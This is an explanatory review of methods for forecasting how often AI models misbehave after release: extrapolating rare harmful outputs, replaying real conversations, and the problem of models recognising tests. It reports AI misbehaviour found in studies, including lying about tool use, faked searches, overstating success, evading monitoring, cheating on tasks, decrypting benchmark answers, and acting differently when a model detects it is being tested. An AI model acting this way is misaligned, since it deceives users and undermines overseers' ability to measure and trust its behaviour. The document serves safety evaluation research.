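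Hard tests can also mislead about how much a model has improved in ordinary use. In tests with simulated users, the share of messages that broke the mental health policy fell 95%, from 18.0% for GPT-5.5 to 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI used recent ChatGPT conversations to forecast violations in ordinary use, it expected a reduction of only about 40%, from 0.03% of replies to 0.02%. The test failure rate was about 600 times the forecast for GPT-5.5 but only 45 times the forecast for Sol, so applying the older model's ratio to Sol's test score would have predicted a rate of 0.0015%, about one-thirteenth of OpenAI's forecast.

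## Forecasting failures in use from tests

The ratio of failures in a test to failures in use can change from one model to the next, as it did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers can't use a fixed factor to predict one from the other. Two newer methods try to predict failures in use more directly. One measures how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolates to a much larger number of prompts. The other has a new model respond to real conversations before its release.

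### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal on the first try may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given bad behaviour. A test that takes one reply per prompt usually can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in a thousand replies from one that never fails. Measuring the elicitation probability shows how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, even if none occurred in the test.

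The method uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, the forecast assumes that

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants fitted to those ten values. The formula comes from the statistics of extreme events. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes such as floods. If so, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, and the researchers extend that line beyond the test.

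Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. That gives c = 31.1 and k = 0.176, and the formula predicts the rest:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that about one of them reaches |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
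| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

With one reply per prompt, the test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, while a million prompts from the same source would have roughly a 70% chance of producing at least one.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the researchers used small samples of these to forecast what would happen with much larger ones. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the small sample instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means that a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low:

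| Forecast | Top-ten method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the prompts | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen danger level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 20 | 300 |

An average error of 50 is large, but it comes mostly from a minority of forecasts, since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a higher figure of 86% for forecasts for 90,000 prompts from samples of 900. Underestimates could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

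Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would produce the term in more than half of its replies.

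The method's advantage was smaller in a test of whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power. The researchers varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when developers most need a forecast.

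All of these forecasts assume that test prompts and prompts in use come from the same source. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by drawing both sets from one pool. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will often resemble future use, but they didn't test what happens when it doesn't, or when attackers adapt. Their largest forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas popular models answer billions of prompts a day.

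Measuring a very small elicitation probability can take an enormous number of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. Suppose a particular harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance in the original model and a 1% chance in the altered one. It is 10,000 times more likely in the altered model, so each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a reply. A thousand samples would contain about ten such replies, giving an estimate of about one in a million. Finding as many with the original model would take about ten million samples.

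### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting method that OpenAI has worked on since at least December 2025. Researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. A grading model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or helping with violence. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same grading model on its real conversations to check the forecast.

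These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as the number of faulty replies per 100,000:

| | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
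| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Across three releases, its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The replays were also better than OpenAI's usual tests of difficult cases at predicting whether a problem would get worse. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right 12 times and the usual tests 7 times. Three of the usual tests' six errors were on extremism, where they found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and the usual tests in 7.

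The much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. It came closer than the replays on 9 of the 20 behaviours, and the replays were no better overall. The simpler forecast did well because many of the rates hadn't changed much. The replays came closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be, so the two forecasts are most useful together.

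Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026. After the model was released, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the real rates. The March forecasts were not significantly better than estimates from the usual tests. The April forecasts were significantly better at first, but their advantage became borderline after the researchers corrected an error that had made the usual tests look worse.

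### What the replays missed

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This kept the model and users the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Simulation differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably fix much of this, since part of the problem was that the replays ran on different software from the real product.

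Emotional reliance is a more worrying case because both of OpenAI's tests wrongly predicted an improvement. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 with simulated users, and the replays predicted slightly fewer bad replies, but in real use the rate of bad replies rose by a factor of about 2.5. People may have started using ChatGPT differently, which neither method would detect.

Each replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how the user would react or how the conversation would develop. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But the earlier turns in each conversation contain the old model's replies, so a new model that gradually leads users astray might look fine.

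Replays also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sent one message, a failure at that rate would happen 4,500 times a week. A replay of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

Calculator hacking, the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of from this period, first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release, but the researchers ran that search only afterwards. Finding one fairly common fault is also little evidence of how many others the method would find.

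### Privacy and outside checks

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow the company to train on their data, and it automatically removed names and other identifying details. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through its API. The forecasts therefore describe a part of ChatGPT's use that may differ from the rest. A company that builds a product on the same model can't assume the rates will apply to its own customers.

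Outsiders don't have access to these conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Forecasts this accurate are useful for an independent check but can't settle a close comparison.

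Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. OpenAI can't let an untested model repeat those actions on live systems, so it has another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator a copy of the original files, examples of past responses and other help, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The simulation now looks realistic to another model, but this doesn't establish that it can forecast an agent's failures.

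Independent measurements could help check such forecasts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2% contained a severe case of overstating success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rates may not hold for other users.

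### When a model recognises the test

All test results are harder to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The test then causes a distribution shift, because its inputs contain signs of testing that are absent in ordinary use. If the model behaves well only when those signs are present, its test score overstates how well it will behave in use.

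How much a test can underestimate a model's failure rate depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 43% of its tests and never fails those, but fails the rest as often as it fails in ordinary use. Its real failure rate is then about 1.75 times (1/0.57) the measured rate. If it recognises 99% of its tests, the real rate is 100 times the measured rate.

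Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which identified at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so replays look almost exactly like real use. But they had asked the copy to look for signs of a test, and a model at work may not detect those signs or act on them.

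The other two measures reflect the model's reasoning more directly. A monitor checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, or whether it acts as its developers intend. It found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests but in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight in general, such as what a grader might reward, appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in those tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

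A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the internal activity of six models with public weights during tests and ordinary conversations to find a direction in that activity associated with awareness of being tested. Researchers can then measure how active that direction is, or strengthen and weaken it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

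### Recent figures

Evaluation awareness often grows during training. In one large training run, it rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

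Measured test awareness has fallen as well as risen between models. GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. The news site Forkast reported rates of 43% for a preliminary version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may have been less aware of the tests than the GPT-5.5 version, or it may have been equally aware but written about it less.

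Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity. A judge uses readings of this activity to score how far that awareness shaped a concrete choice in each transcript. The share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without those estimates, nobody can use the 43% to correct a safety score.

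### Does awareness change behaviour?

One way to find out whether a model behaves differently in tests is to tell it that it is in one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models tend to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the experiment very tentative, since it took a couple of days and tested one task with one sentence, the one that looked most promising in earlier work. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, but it may not occur in other tasks.

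OpenAI researchers found no such effect in a broader comparison. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change the results. Telling them what the evaluation was testing did change the results substantially, and correct and wrong descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

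All six models in that study did worse in the tests than in similar situations in real use. People usually fear the opposite, that models will behave better when watched. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what was being tested. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would normally respect. The real situations were similar to the tests but not identical, so harder test cases could explain some of the gap.

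These results count against the general conclusion of *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey which argues that models' awareness of being tested, if unmitigated, compromises what people conclude from tests. Awareness can raise or lower a score, or barely change it. It can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers, so its score could overstate how well it searches.

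Good behaviour in a test needn't be part of a plan to deceive. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers changed the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model. Pushing it towards sycophancy increased its awareness of being tested about as much as pushing it towards scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). A model that tries to give researchers what they want may therefore look much like one that is hiding its goals.

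Researchers have also tried to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write code in a particular style only during tests. When the researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, it wrote as it would in use, even during a test. They could confirm this because they had created the difference themselves. With an ordinary model, they wouldn't know how it would behave in use.

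Another approach is to train the model to help evaluators learn how it really behaves. According to *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, training on documents about such cooperation closed 70% to 100% of the gap between tests and use in five settings. A developer would still need a separate way to check that the model was cooperating and hadn't just learned to appear so.

### Which failures each method can forecast

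| | Frequent failures | Rare failures | New uses | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying conversations | Median error of a factor of 1.5 | Not below about 1 in 200,000 messages | Only if they resemble earlier uses | No |
| Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts | Possible, but counting them is simpler | Often within a factor of ten | No | No |
| Tests of difficult cases | Poor guide to the rate | Can find them but not say how common they are | If testers think of them | Only with an adaptive attacker |

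All of these methods have difficulty with new uses. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents in which it misbehaved. The company then built tests from those failures, and models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is good evidence that a test can predict behaviour when it closely matches the work. But OpenAI could write the tests only because the failures had already happened, and it caught them during internal use, before a wider release.

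Both forecasts assume that future prompts will be chosen the way past users chose them, which isn't true of adaptive attackers. When Jain and colleagues gave attackers equal numbers of attempts, only those who could see their earlier attempts ever succeeded, so a forecast based on the others would have missed the danger. The best available way to estimate what an adaptive attacker can do is still to let one try, with a stated number of attempts.

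For ordinary use, the two forecasting methods could make up for each other's weaknesses. A developer could replay real conversations to find those in which a new model comes closest to failing, sample many replies to each, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities of failure. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they occur, then correcting for the extra weight. Either approach might extend the forecasts to failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one.
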